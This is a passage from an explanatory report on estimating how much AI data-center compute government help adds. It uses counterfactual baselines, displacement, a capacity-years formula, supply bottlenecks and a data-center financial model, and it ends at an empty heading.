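# How Much AI Compute Does Government Facilitation Add?

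## What counts as compute that government added

AI data centers are buildings full of specialised chips and the cooling and electrical equipment that the chips need. Private firms build them to train AI models and to run those models for customers. Compute is the computing capacity inside them. Many governments want more of it and help the firms that build it by leasing out public land, speeding up permits, lending money, cutting taxes, or promising to buy some of what a data center produces. Facilitation means any such help for a data center that a private firm owns. Announcements of these projects normally give the gross capacity, which is the full size of the project. The help may have caused only some of that capacity, or none of it, since the firm might have built the same thing anyway, perhaps a little later or in a neighbouring state.

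The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of the US Department of Energy, wants a private AI data center at the Savannah River Site, a federal nuclear reservation in South Carolina. In July 2026 it chose the company Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. NNSA (2026) described a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, natural gas at first and nuclear power later, and added that the selection was not a final lease award. Under NNSA's request for proposals, the leaseholder would design, finance, permit, build, own and operate the project, so the government's main contribution is the land. If Amentum signs the lease and builds the data center, how much compute the lease added depends on what would have happened without it. If no other site would have been suitable, the lease added the full gigawatt. If Amentum or a competitor would have installed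 the same chips in Georgia in the same month, the lease moved the compute to South Carolina without increasing the national total.

### Units

A gigawatt is a unit of electric power, and a single campus can have three or four different figures in gigawatts. The one closest to computing is IT power, the power that the computing equipment can draw. Total facility power is higher because it includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI is a research institute that sizes data centers from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless Epoch has better information about a site. A campus with 1 gigawatt of facility power therefore has about 0.71 to 0.83 gigawatts for its computers.

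A the generating capacity planned for a data center can also be much larger than its computing load. In Paducah, Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield plans a campus on the grounds of a former federal uranium enrichment plant. POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* reports up to 1.8 gigawatts of utility capacity, more than 1.2 gigawatts of compute load and up to 4.6 gigawatts of dedicated generation. The last figure includes 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, which only store electricity. Taking the largest number as the size of the data center would overstate its computing load almost fourfold.

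A site's computing capacity depends on its chips as well as its power, because some chips do more computation per watt than others. Analysts therefore convert any mix of chips into the number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, that would match its peak speed. One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.019 million H100-equivalents at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. That is about 1.24 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts worldwide deliveries up to late 2025 at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, so one gigawatt of IT power with Abilene's chips would have equalled about 8 percent of that total. Epoch expects four in five of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of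 the truth. It also notes that average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

The last unit is capacity multiplied by years, because dates matter as much as sizes. One gigawatt that runs for two years supplies 2 gigawatt-years, and so does half a gigawatt over four. This unit also captures what large campuses supply as they open in stages. Abilene's first building, 103 megawatts, reached full operation around September 26, 2025, and Epoch's date for the last two of its eight buildings is November 1, 2026. On Epoch's dates, the campus supplies about 0.32 gigawatt-years between those two dates, all of which would be missed if the whole campus were counted only from November 2026.

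### The forms that help takes

The cheapest form of facilitation is convening, in which officials bring together investors, utilities and builders who might not have committed without one another. In Pike County, Ohio, the Department of Energy joined with the utility American Electric Power and a consortium led by Japan's SoftBank on a plan for a 10-gigawatt data center. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* lists 21 potential funding partners for the gas generation at that site, including Mizuho Bank and Goldman Sachs.

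Leases of public land give a developer a large site from a single owner, sometimes with power lines, water and roads already on it. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), officials hope the leases can overcome growing local opposition as well as speed up AI. But a lease often doesn't supply electricity. The research organisation RAND compared 31 candidate sites in *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* and concluded that nearly every federal one lacks the existing generation for a gigawatt-scale data center. RAND calls energy a binding constraint, which means that where power is short, more land adds no compute unless the power supply also grows.

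An agency helps with permits by finishing its reviews sooner or dropping some of them. President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 directs agencies to do this and to offer financial support, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* explains. The order itself, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, lists loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements.

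The government can lend money directly or guarantee a private loan, promising to repay the lender if the borrower fails to, which lowers the interest the borrower pays. The money may go to a supplier of the data centers. *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026) describes a federal loan of $3.26 billion for roughly 100 transmission projects in Texas, which help any data center that connects to the lines. Tax breaks and grants lower the cost of a particular location. The economist Timothy Bartik defines such incentives by their aim of affecting a firm's decision about where to locate, whether to expand, or whether to keep jobs in place. An offtake agreement is a promise, made before a plant exists, to buy its output, whether computing time or electricity. A developer can use this promise to seek a bank loan.

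### Actual minus counterfactual

Additional compute is an area's actual compute at a given date minus its counterfactual compute, which is what it would have had at that date if the government had not acted. British officials have applied this subtraction to public spending for decades. *Additionality Guide* (Dancer 2014), written for the English housing agency, gives an example using jobs. Employment in a district rises from 8,000 to 20,000 over ten years with a programme in place, and would have reached 15,000 without it. The gross change is 12,000 jobs, but the programme added only 5,000. If employment would have fallen to 5,000 without the programme, then the programme added 15,000 jobs, more than the gross change. The starting level is not part of the subtraction, so counting what has opened since a policy began does not measure the policy's effect.

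The UK Treasury's current manual, *The Green Book (2026)*, likewise makes business as usual the benchmark for every option. For AI data centers, business as usual is a building boom, so the counterfactual is high and keeps changing. Nobody can observe it either, which is why the OECD's *British International Investment's investor contribution* calls assessing additionality one of the most difficult and contested parts of development finance.

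Announcements also fail to distinguish between four things a government may have changed: whether the project is built at all, when it opens, where it is, and who builds and controls it. The Paducah partners made a claim about timing. In a joint statement quoted by Rigzone, they said the site's existing power lines, water supply and roads "significantly" accelerate the start of work. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish whether Brookfield would have built the same capacity elsewhere.

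A federal loan offer from October 2026 is harder to classify. The Department of Energy conditionally offered Constellation Energy up to $5 billion for uprates, which are modifications that raise the output of existing reactors, and expected them to add nearly 1.1 gigawatts of electricity. Google and Amazon had already signed 20-year agreements with Constellation to support about 1.08 gigawatts of uprates, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026). Crediting the loan with the full 1.1 gigawatts would mean assuming that those agreements would have produced no uprates without it. Constellation's chief executive claimed only that the money could help the company "move faster and go further". But the company had not made a final decision on any uprate, so the loan could still lead it to approve one or two that it would otherwise have dropped.

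Control is the easiest of the four to overlook because it doesn't change the total amount of compute. If NNSA's choice of Amentum only decides which developer uses chips that some developer would have installed anyway, the lease adds no compute. Which company gets those chips may still matter a good deal.

### A state, a country, the world

The size of the effect depends on the area. The table shows how many gigawatt-years the lease would add in the first two years of a hypothetical 1-gigawatt campus at Savannah River, under five counterfactuals. The figures exclude knock-on effects on other projects.

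| What would have happened without the lease | South Carolina | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campus anywhere | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same campus on the same date in Georgia | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same campus on the same date in Norway | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The same campus in South Carolina, six months later | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same capacity in South Carolina on the same date, from another developer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

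In the second case, a governor's report of 2 gigawatt-years is accurate for South Carolina, but it is a mistake to add the governors' figures together and call the sum a national gain.

European law distinguishes between aid that determines whether an investment happens and aid that determines where, because the European Union limits what its members may pay to attract investment. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on Regional State Aid 2022-2027* (2023), regional aid is lawful only if it changes what the firm does. This can be proved by showing either that the investment would not have been profitable enough anywhere in the European Economic Area, or that the firm would have invested somewhere else and the aid offsets the disadvantages of the assisted region. Large firms must support their claim with documents, and the Commission wants ones from the time of the decision, such as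 board minutes and internal business plans. The parties can still disagree. Lexxion's *Incentive Effect of State Aid to a Large Investment Project* recounts a dispute between Hungary and the Commission over whether an aided project really had an alternative site in China, in which case the aid would have brought the whole investment to Europe without increasing the world total.

The choice of area also affects displacement, the share of a helped project's capacity that is offset by less building elsewhere in the area. Two data centers can compete for the same chips, turbines, electricians or capital, and when one gets them, the other must wait. The Green Book makes the same point about a government loan, since the business that receives it hires workers and occupies premises that other firms might have used. A larger area includes more of the projects that lose out. Dancer similarly expects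 displacement to rise with the size of the area because a larger area contains more competitors.

British evaluations support him on average. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (2009) collected results from more than 280 of them and found mean displacement of 21.5 percent at the sub-regional level and 29.6 percent at the regional level. Displacement did not rise in the category nearest to construction, regeneration through physical infrastructure, where it was 38.7 percent sub-regionally and 37.4 percent regionally. None of these figures should be used in an estimate for data centers. The study measured only displacement among firms that sell similar products, while the main worry with data centers is competition for inputs, and its authors caution against applying the result to physical outputs. If chipmakers are selling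 every chip they can make, each chip installed in South Carolina is unavailable elsewhere, so displacement for the world is close to 100 percent even if it is low for the state.

### One act, or everything a government does

Governments also slow data centers down. They require permits, counties refuse to rezone land, and courts hear lawsuits. Suppose that a review ordinarily takes 18 months and a new fast track cuts it to 6. The fast track brings the project forward by a year, but the net effect of government is still a six-month delay compared with no review. The same distinction applies to the motive that SEJ mentions for using federal land. Insofar as a federal lease gets a project past county opposition, one level of government is undoing what another did, so the net effect of all levels together is smaller than the effect of the lease and could be negative.

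The useful baseline for deciding whether to repeat a policy removes only that policy and leaves every other law and programme in force. The Commission's baseline also removes other public aid. For larger cases, which member states must notify individually, the Commission considers what the firm would have done with no aid from any public authority in the European Economic Area. This excludes rival aid offers from within the area but keeps planning rules and ordinary taxes.

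The effects of individual government acts cannot simply be added together. If a 1-gigawatt campus needs a lease, a permit and a loan guarantee, removing any one of them loses the whole gigawatt. Each act therefore has an effect of 1 gigawatt, and the three effects sum to 3 gigawatts. The sum can also be too low: if a project has two guarantees and either would have satisfied the bank, removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, even though the project needed at least one. Treating a package of measures as one act avoids both errors. Dividing credit within the package is a separate exercise, usually called attribution, which the UK government's *Supplementary guidance to ICF results methodology notes* (2025), on climate finance, distinguishes from additionality.

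### The formula

Most of this fits into one line. Let K be the capacity of a helped project and T the date on which it opens. Let q be the tipping probability, the chance that without the help the project would not have gone ahead in the area at all. If it would have gone ahead anyway, the help brought it forward by m months. Let d be displacement. Then, up to some later date H, with T and H in years,

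**additional capacity-years = (1 − d) × K × [q × (H − T) + (1 − q) × m/12]**

The first term in the square brackets covers a project that would not have happened without the help, so the area gains K for the whole period from T to H. The second covers a project that was coming anyway, so the gain lasts only for the m months until it would have opened without the help. The factor in front deducts what other projects lost. The values of q and d must refer to the same area. For the United States, a campus that would otherwise have gone to Georgia counts in q as a project that was coming anyway, so counting Georgia's loss under d as well would deduct it twice.

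As an example, suppose K = 1 gigawatt, q = 0.1, m = 6, d = 0.5, and H is two years after opening. The tipping share, q, is within the 2 to 25 percent that Bartik considers likely for ordinary state and local incentives in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*. The other values are round numbers for illustration. The term in brackets is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, and half of that is 0.325 gigawatt-years. The gross figure is 2 gigawatt-years, so the help caused about 16 percent of it. If K is IT power and the chips are like Abilene's, the gain is about 400,000 H100-equivalents for one year.

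Very little of this gain lasts. For the first six months the area has, on average, 0.5 gigawatts more than it would have had, because whether the help tipped the project or only hastened it, the campus would not yet have opened without it. After that only the one-in-ten chance of tipping remains, and the gain falls to 0.05 gigawatts. Six months at 0.5 gigawatts and eighteen months at 0.05 add up to the 0.325 gigawatt-years. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the horizon, H. Over five years the same project yields 0.475 gigawatt-years out of 5, or 9.5 percent, and as the horizon lengthens the share falls toward (1 − d) × q, which is 5 percent here. Over two years, doubling the acceleration, m, to twelve months raises the result to 0.55 gigawatt-years, whereas doubling the tipping probability, q, raises it only to 0.4, so a two-year estimate needs a good value for m at least as much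 as for q.

The formula holds only if the campus would have opened before H without the help. If the help saved three years and the horizon is two years, the campus would not otherwise have opened during the period, so H − T must replace m/12.

The formula doesn't account for the chance that a project never opens. Whether the Savannah River project will open is far from settled, and a 50 percent chance of completion would halve the expected gain. The formula also has no term for help that makes a project larger, though one can treat the extra buildings as a second project with a higher q. A campus that opens in stages needs a separate calculation for each building. The value of m can also be negative. In a RAND workshop exercise, community opposition and litigation over a federally approved site grew into a crisis that threatened the development, and a firm in that position might have opened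 sooner on private land.

Measuring capacity in gigawatts also ignores the age of the chips. A campus that opens six months early fills up with the chips on sale at that time, whereas if it had opened on schedule it would have had newer ones that do more computing per watt. From the scheduled opening date until its owner replaces the hardware, the campus may therefore have less computing power than it would have had without the acceleration. This makes acceleration worth somewhat less in H100-equivalents than in gigawatt-years.

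Finally, displacement is a single number in the formula, but in practice it varies between projects and with how many are built. The Texas transmission lines might also allow data centers that never asked for help to connect, in which case d for that loan is below zero. Competition for chips and turbines raises displacement, and it grows with the number of projects. Ten campuses that open in the same year bid against one another, so the tenth displaces more than the first, and a total for all helped projects needs its own range.

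## Economic models: which shortage holds back the buildout

An AI data center needs chips, electricity, a site and money, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Economists say such inputs combine in fixed proportions. If they do, the scarcest input limits how much compute can be built, and government help with any other input adds none. Applying this argument requires knowing which input is scarcest, and the evidence on that is less clear than the argument.

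### The scarcest input

Measure each input by the gigawatts of IT power that this year's supply of it could support. Then

**new capacity = min(chips, power, sites, capital)**

where min picks the smallest number in the list. Suppose a country can get chips for 10 gigawatts, power for 8, sites for 15 and capital for 12. Its firms can build 8 gigawatts. If the government leases out land for another 3 gigawatts, the country has sites for 18 and still builds 8. A loan guarantee that brings in more capital adds nothing either. One more gigawatt of power adds a full gigawatt of compute, but 3 more add only 2, because at 10 gigawatts the country runs out of chips. With chips for only 8.5 gigawatts, those 3 gigawatts of power would have added just half a gigawatt. Even help with the scarcest input is worth little when another input is almost as scarce.

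In practice, inputs are more flexible than the formula implies. Firms can keep old chips running or buy a more expensive generator, and high prices encourage suppliers to expand. Chip factories and turbine plants need at least a year to expand, so the formula is a fair approximation over about a year but a poor one over five. Some inputs are also easier to move than others. Chips and money can go to most countries if export controls allow it, whereas a grid connection serves one site. Power can therefore be short in one place and plentiful in another, while a chip shortage affects everyone.

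### What was short in late 2026

When an input limits the buildout, its price rises, and buyers wait for it and get less than they wanted. By these signs, chips, memory and power equipment were all in short supply in 2026, and money was becoming scarce for some firms.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In June its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). By September the shortage covered its 3- and 2-nanometre production processes and CoWoS, the packaging step that joins processors and memory into one unit (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). TSMC had not confirmed a report that packaging prices may rise by as much as a fifth (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Memory is also in short supply.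 Nvidia's supply commitments grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, which the company attributed mainly to multiyear memory contracts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

Chip supply is nevertheless growing very fast, and chips are short because demand has grown even faster. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Higher prices may explain some of that increase, but hardly all of it.

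Power equipment is slow to arrive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the average wait for a large transformer in North America at more than two years, compared with a one-year wait before the pandemic. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. The Information reports that GE Vernova is raising its prices, as expected when a product is scarce. New power plants also have to connect to the grid. In 2024 the median American project waited 30 months for approval of its connection request and another 35 months to begin commercial operation. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, calls long lead times for transformers, turbines and power lines the "binding constraint" on the AI buildout.

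Long waits show that power equipment is scarce, but neither they nor counts of stalled projects show that it is scarcer than chips. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a February finding by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity announced for 2026 showed no sign of construction. TechSpot counts more than 25 gigawatts of projects scheduled for 2027, with less than 10 under construction, and names both the grid and hardware supply as constraints. Many announced projects may never have been serious. According to industry insiders cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, about two-thirds of data center requests for power are dropped once developers have to pay.

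Sightline also observed that developers who signed power and equipment contracts early were bringing capacity online rapidly, so chips evidently reached the firms that were ready to install them. This would happen if power limited the total, but also if chips limited the total and chipmakers favoured customers who were ready. Only a general power shortage, though, would leave chips unused worldwide. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power his company's biggest issue, which suggests that a single firm can end up with idle chips. But rationing at TSMC is hard to reconcile with a worldwide stock of them. Most likely, chips and memory limited the world total in 2026, while power determined which sites got the chips and when.

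Power could soon become the limit even for the world as a whole. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that TSMC can package over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. If TSMC reaches that target, chip output could roughly double within a year, while a developer who orders a large turbine now may still be waiting for delivery.

Financing has tightened more for some companies than for others. The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) describes rising yields on the bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, and a record cost of insuring Meta's debt. In late October the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a better than even chance that the company would default within five years, according to The Daily Upside's *Alphabet and Microsoft Earnings Will Put Investors’ AI Stress to the Test*. The largest firms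 are much safer, though some now spend more than they take in. Alphabet burned about $9 billion of cash in the third quarter, while Microsoft generated $18.6 billion, as ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and run about $163 billion short of cash, although this estimate comes second-hand from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

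Lenders can still lend against the nearly $1.7 trillion of unfilled orders that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet hold. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes AI demand in the three companies' October results as "hot". So far the shortage of capital seems to limit particular firms rather than the whole industry.

### How a chip shortage moves compute around

If chips are the limit, a new data center can only take chips that another one would have used. Suppose this year's chips are enough for 20 gigawatts, while sites with power and funding are ready for 24, with 14 in the United States and 10 elsewhere. If chipmakers ration chips in proportion to ready capacity, American sites get enough for 11.67 gigawatts and the rest of the world gets enough for 8.33.

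Now a federal program makes another 2 gigawatts of American sites ready. The same 20 gigawatts of chips are spread across 26 gigawatts of sites, so the new sites get 1.54 gigawatts of chips. Without the program, 0.90 gigawatts of those chips would have gone to other American sites and 0.64 to sites abroad. The program therefore adds nothing to the world's compute but raises the American total by 0.64 gigawatts, about a third of the 2 gigawatts a press release would report. Displacement is 100 percent for the world and 58 percent for the United States.

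The 58 percent is the American share of ready capacity before the program began, 14 out of 24. Under proportional rationing, the share of chips that a helped campus takes from other campuses in its own country equals that country's share of ready capacity, which is a disadvantage for the leading country. In May 2025 the United States hosted nearly three in four of the most advanced AI clusters, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If the American share of ready sites is about as large, a helped American campus takes about three-quarters of its chips from other American campuses, while a helped campus in Norway would take nearly all of its chips from abroad.

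Actual rationing is not proportional. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, recently obtained more of it. Amazon can decide where to install its chips. If the government helps Amazon open a campus in Indiana while its chip supply stays fixed, the national gain depends on whether Amazon would otherwise have put those chips in Ohio or in Spain.

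Worldwide displacement falls below 100 percent when extra demand brings out extra supply. Elasticity measures this response: it is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, or sellers raise their output, when the price goes up by 1 percent. In a market where the price balances supply and demand,

**worldwide displacement = demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)**

If chipmakers cannot raise output at all, supply elasticity is zero and displacement is complete. Displacement is two-thirds if supply responds to price half as strongly as demand does, and one-half if the two respond equally.

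Suppliers respond to shortages, but slowly. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes orders spilling over from TSMC to other chip foundries and to assembly and testing firms. Tom's Hardware reports that by July TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much new equipment as it had first estimated. But some of those machines now take eight months to arrive, and GlobalFoundries, which has a $2 billion contract to make a packaging component for TSMC, will not reach volume production until 2028. Displacement should therefore be nearly complete for a year or two and lower after that.

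The Defense Production Act lets the federal government put some customers ahead of others for scarce parts such as turbines and transformers, but this doesn't increase the supply. Support for a new transformer factory does eventually increase it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour such support only where a lack of investment, rather than a lack of skilled workers or materials, limits production.

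### The Carnegie model of a 100-megawatt data center

The bottleneck formula assumes that firms want to build as much as they can. Whether they do, and how much government help is worth to them, depends on profit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate this for ten countries with a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center, built on a new site and owned by a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company such as Google or Amazon).

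For each country, the model takes twelve years of revenue and subtracts the cost of chips, construction, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. It adds a terminal value for later years, equal to eight times the center's average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It then discounts future cash at about 6 percent a year after inflation, and the total is the life cycle value, about $10 billion for the American center. Since the model has already subtracted the cost of chips, this value is profit beyond the cost of capital.

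In one version of the power supply, the owner runs gas turbines or engines on site until a grid connection is ready. In the other, it waits for the grid. The published results are the average of the two. In the United States, the center starts up after 18 months with on-site power or 30 months with grid power, then takes another year to reach full load.

Revenue is less certain. The authors assume that the center's Nvidia GB200 chips rent for $10 an hour at first and are busy 70 percent of the time. Rents fall as better chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years, with similar economics each time, and pays for everything from its own cash flow. The authors call these assumptions contestable and trust the model's trends more than any single figure.

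The table gives the losses for the American center. Moderate tariffs mean a 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60 percent of it.

| Change | Loss ($ million) | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 | 8.8% |
| Opening 12 months late | 543 | 5.4% |
| Electricity price up 100% | 441 | 4.4% |
| Opening 6 months late | 353 | 3.5% |
| No state tax incentives | 338 | 3.4% |
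| Electricity price up 50% | 221 | 2.2% |
| Opening 3 months late | 178 | 1.8% |
| Moderate server tariffs | 172 | 1.7% |
| Turbine cost up 100% (on-site version only) | 168 | 1.7% |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | 61 | 0.6% |

Delay is the most expensive item, at roughly $45 million to $60 million a month. Most of that is discounting, because the owner receives the same revenue later. If a $10 billion stream of profit starts a year later, a 6 percent discount rate takes $566 million off its present value, which is close to the model's $543 million for a twelve-month delay. A six-month delay loses more than half as much as a twelve-month delay because the model discounts in whole years. The longer delay can push the purchase of chips into the following year, which recovers part of the cost. The authors describe this as an artifact.

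They also argue that early compute helps an AI developer train better models and win customers. The revenue estimate is based on rental prices and leaves out these benefits, so a developer in a close race may value getting compute a month earlier at much more than $60 million.

### Projects that go ahead anyway

If the American center opened a year late, paid double for electricity, lost its state tax incentives and faced moderate tariffs, the separate losses would add up to about $1.5 billion, leaving a project worth $8.5 billion. A firm would build such a project somewhere without any help, so the national tipping share, q, should be small for hyperscalers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think money spent subsidising electricity for data centers would probably be wasted, since projects that can get online will earn enough without it.

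A few percent of a project's value can easily decide where it is built. In the model, the United Arab Emirates, where projects start soonest, beats the United States by 3.5 percent of life cycle value, about as much as a set of state tax incentives adds or a six-month delay takes away. Another year of delay would move the United States from second place to fifth. Because each month saved is worth tens of millions of dollars, firms will apply for faster permits even when they would have built anyway, so a long list of applicants is poor evidence that a program caused their projects.

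The model estimates the value of a single data center and puts no limit on the supply of chips, so it can't show how much the industry would build in total. The paper calls for a shift in relative progress toward democracies rather than an overall acceleration of the buildout, and it doesn't claim that faster permits would raise the world total.

### Thin margins and weak borrowers

All this depends on the $10 billion life cycle value, which is very sensitive to revenue. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises that value by about 8.5 percent, so a fall in revenue of just over 3 percent would reduce it as much as a year's delay would. If the same relation holds for large decreases, the value falls to zero when revenue is 59 percent lower, with the chips initially renting for about $4 an hour instead of $10. When revenue is 55 percent lower, the center is worth about $650 million, and the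 $338 million from state tax incentives is about half of that. Government help could decide whether a fair number of such marginal projects go ahead. These projects may become common, since analysts at Gartner, a research firm, expect AI revenue from 2027 to 2030 to be too low for profitable returns on all the planned investment, as The Daily Upside reports.

Many owners also can't raise capital at 6 percent. Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers' own cash flow to cover about half of the $2.9 trillion it forecasts for data centers through 2029, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the rest has to come from outside financing. For a firm whose capital costs 12 percent after inflation, a year's delay cuts a project's value by 10.7 percent, nearly twice the hyperscaler's loss, and the project is worth less to begin with. Delays can also make lenders renegotiate or withdraw. For a company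 in CoreWeave's position, a loan guarantee or a quick permit might decide whether a project happens.

While chips are short, the guarantee changes who owns the compute but adds little to the total. Without it, another buyer would take the chips that CoreWeave couldn't afford and might well install them in the same country, so the country may not gain a data center. The guarantee would add more if the whole industry were short of money and chips were going unsold, but Nvidia's results show no sign of that yet.

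### When time saved becomes capacity

A policy that speeds up every campus raises capacity for longer than speeding up a single campus, which gives only a temporary gain. Axios reports that nearly 6 gigawatts of data centers came online in 2025. If an industry adds 6 gigawatts a year and every project from now on opens six months sooner, total capacity will be 3 gigawatts higher for as long as the policy and the pace of building last. At 12 gigawatts a year, the gain would be 6 gigawatts. So where power is the limit, faster grid connections add capacity even if they don't lead to any additional projects.

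Government facilitation that finishes sites sooner adds compute only if there are chips to fill them. If chips are the limit, buildings finished six months early will stand empty for that extra time.

Acceleration adds to the world's compute without displacing any elsewhere if it lets a site open in time to use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect operators to sign longer contracts with chip designers, which could fix delivery dates far in advance. If the power is late, the chips then sit in a warehouse while newer models make them obsolete.

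### Power without the grid

Firms that face a long wait for the grid can generate their own electricity, so the state has less to offer them. Using 20 American projects in Epoch AI's database, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that sites using mainly on-site power took an average of 13 months to start their first phase, compared with 25 for those relying on the grid. In the model, they used 18 months for on-site power and 30 for the grid, partly because the database may favour unusually fast projects and partly because queues have grown.

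The acceleration that a government can claim depends on the firm's best alternative:

**m = min(grid time, on-site time) − time with help**

Suppose a program for faster grid connections cuts a data center's wait from 30 months to 12. A firm that would otherwise have waited for the grid opens 18 months sooner, but a firm that would have bought turbines and opened after 18 months saves only 6. If the program had cut the wait only to 20 months, the second firm would have opened no sooner, though it might have liked the cheaper electricity.

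Firms can afford the more expensive option because electricity is a small part of their costs. IFP, an American think tank, estimated in early 2025 that the power for an AI chip cost about 5 percent as much per year as the hardware. In the Carnegie model, doubling turbine costs does less damage than a three-month delay. Around 30 percent of planned American data centers are expected to use on-site power, according to an analysis by the research firm Cleanview that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite.

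Bypassing the grid with on-site gas turbines has limits. If every developer orders turbines, the turbine factories become the bottleneck, and each order makes another customer wait. Governments also keep some control, because gas turbines need air permits. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran turbines at its first Colossus data center before it had formal permits, but the paper treats that as an exception. On-site generation works well for hundreds of megawatts but much less well for several gigawatts, because contractors have little experience at that scale and the supply is harder to keep reliable. Government help with grid power should therefore save the most time for the largest campuses, and much less for a 200-megawatt site whose owner has already ordered turbines.

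## Statistical studies of tax breaks and changes in the rules

The Carnegie model's conclusions about what firms would build without help depend on assumed rents and costs. Statistical studies compare what firms did after a state cut a tax or changed a rule with an estimate of what they would have done otherwise. Most of this evidence concerns state tax incentives, which have a longer record than other kinds of facilitation. Published estimates of the tipping share, q, range from 2 percent to 90 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

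### How a study builds a counterfactual

Investment in Virginia's data centers rose after the state widened its sales tax exemption in the 2010s, but firms everywhere were moving their computing to the cloud then. Researchers estimate how much of such an increase would have happened anyway by comparing the state with other places.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in places without the policy from the change in places with it. Suppose Georgia and a neighbouring state each have 100 megawatts of data centers. Georgia then exempts servers from sales tax, and five years later it has 400 megawatts and its neighbour has 300. Georgia gained 300 and the neighbour 200, so the estimated effect of the exemption is 100 megawatts. This is right only if the two states would otherwise have grown equally, which is doubtful if Georgia's legislature acted because developers were already looking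 at Atlanta. Competition between the states causes another error. If 50 of Georgia's megawatts would have been built in the neighbouring state without the exemption, each state would have reached 350. Georgia's true gain is then 50 megawatts, half the estimate, and the two states' combined capacity is no higher than it would have been.

Another method compares the place that won a project with the runner-up, which should resemble the winner because it was also on the firm's shortlist. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025), an assessment of Georgia's exemption, describes how North Carolina and Virginia competed for an Apple data center in 2009. North Carolina quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million to Apple over three decades, and Apple went there. A researcher could use Virginia's later growth to estimate how North Carolina would have grown without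 Apple. But Apple had some reason to prefer North Carolina, and that reason may have attracted other firms too. The comparison also measures what a place gains from winning a project, not whether the tax break won it.

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of several places, chosen because the mix followed the same path as the place under study until the policy began. Some combination of Ohio, Tennessee and North Carolina might track Georgia's capacity up to 2018, when its exemption began, and then stand in for a Georgia without one. The method fails for a place unlike any other. Northern Virginia has 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), and no average of smaller markets can reproduce its history. (JLARC is the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the investigative arm of Virginia's legislature.)

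An instrumental variable shifts the supposed cause and has no other way of affecting the outcome. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses one because developers look for cheap power, so a plain comparison of states would confuse the effect of data centers on electricity prices with the effect of prices on data centers. The instrument is the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. It helps predict where data centers are, and Watten and colleagues argue that it has no separate influence on power prices once they control for population and economic output. The estimate would be wrong if the highways also attracted factories that changed the utilities' costs. A study of tax breaks would need an instrument for the tax break itself, such as an election so close that chance decided who wrote the tax law. Even then, the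 winners probably changed other policies that affect data centers.

### What ordinary incentives do

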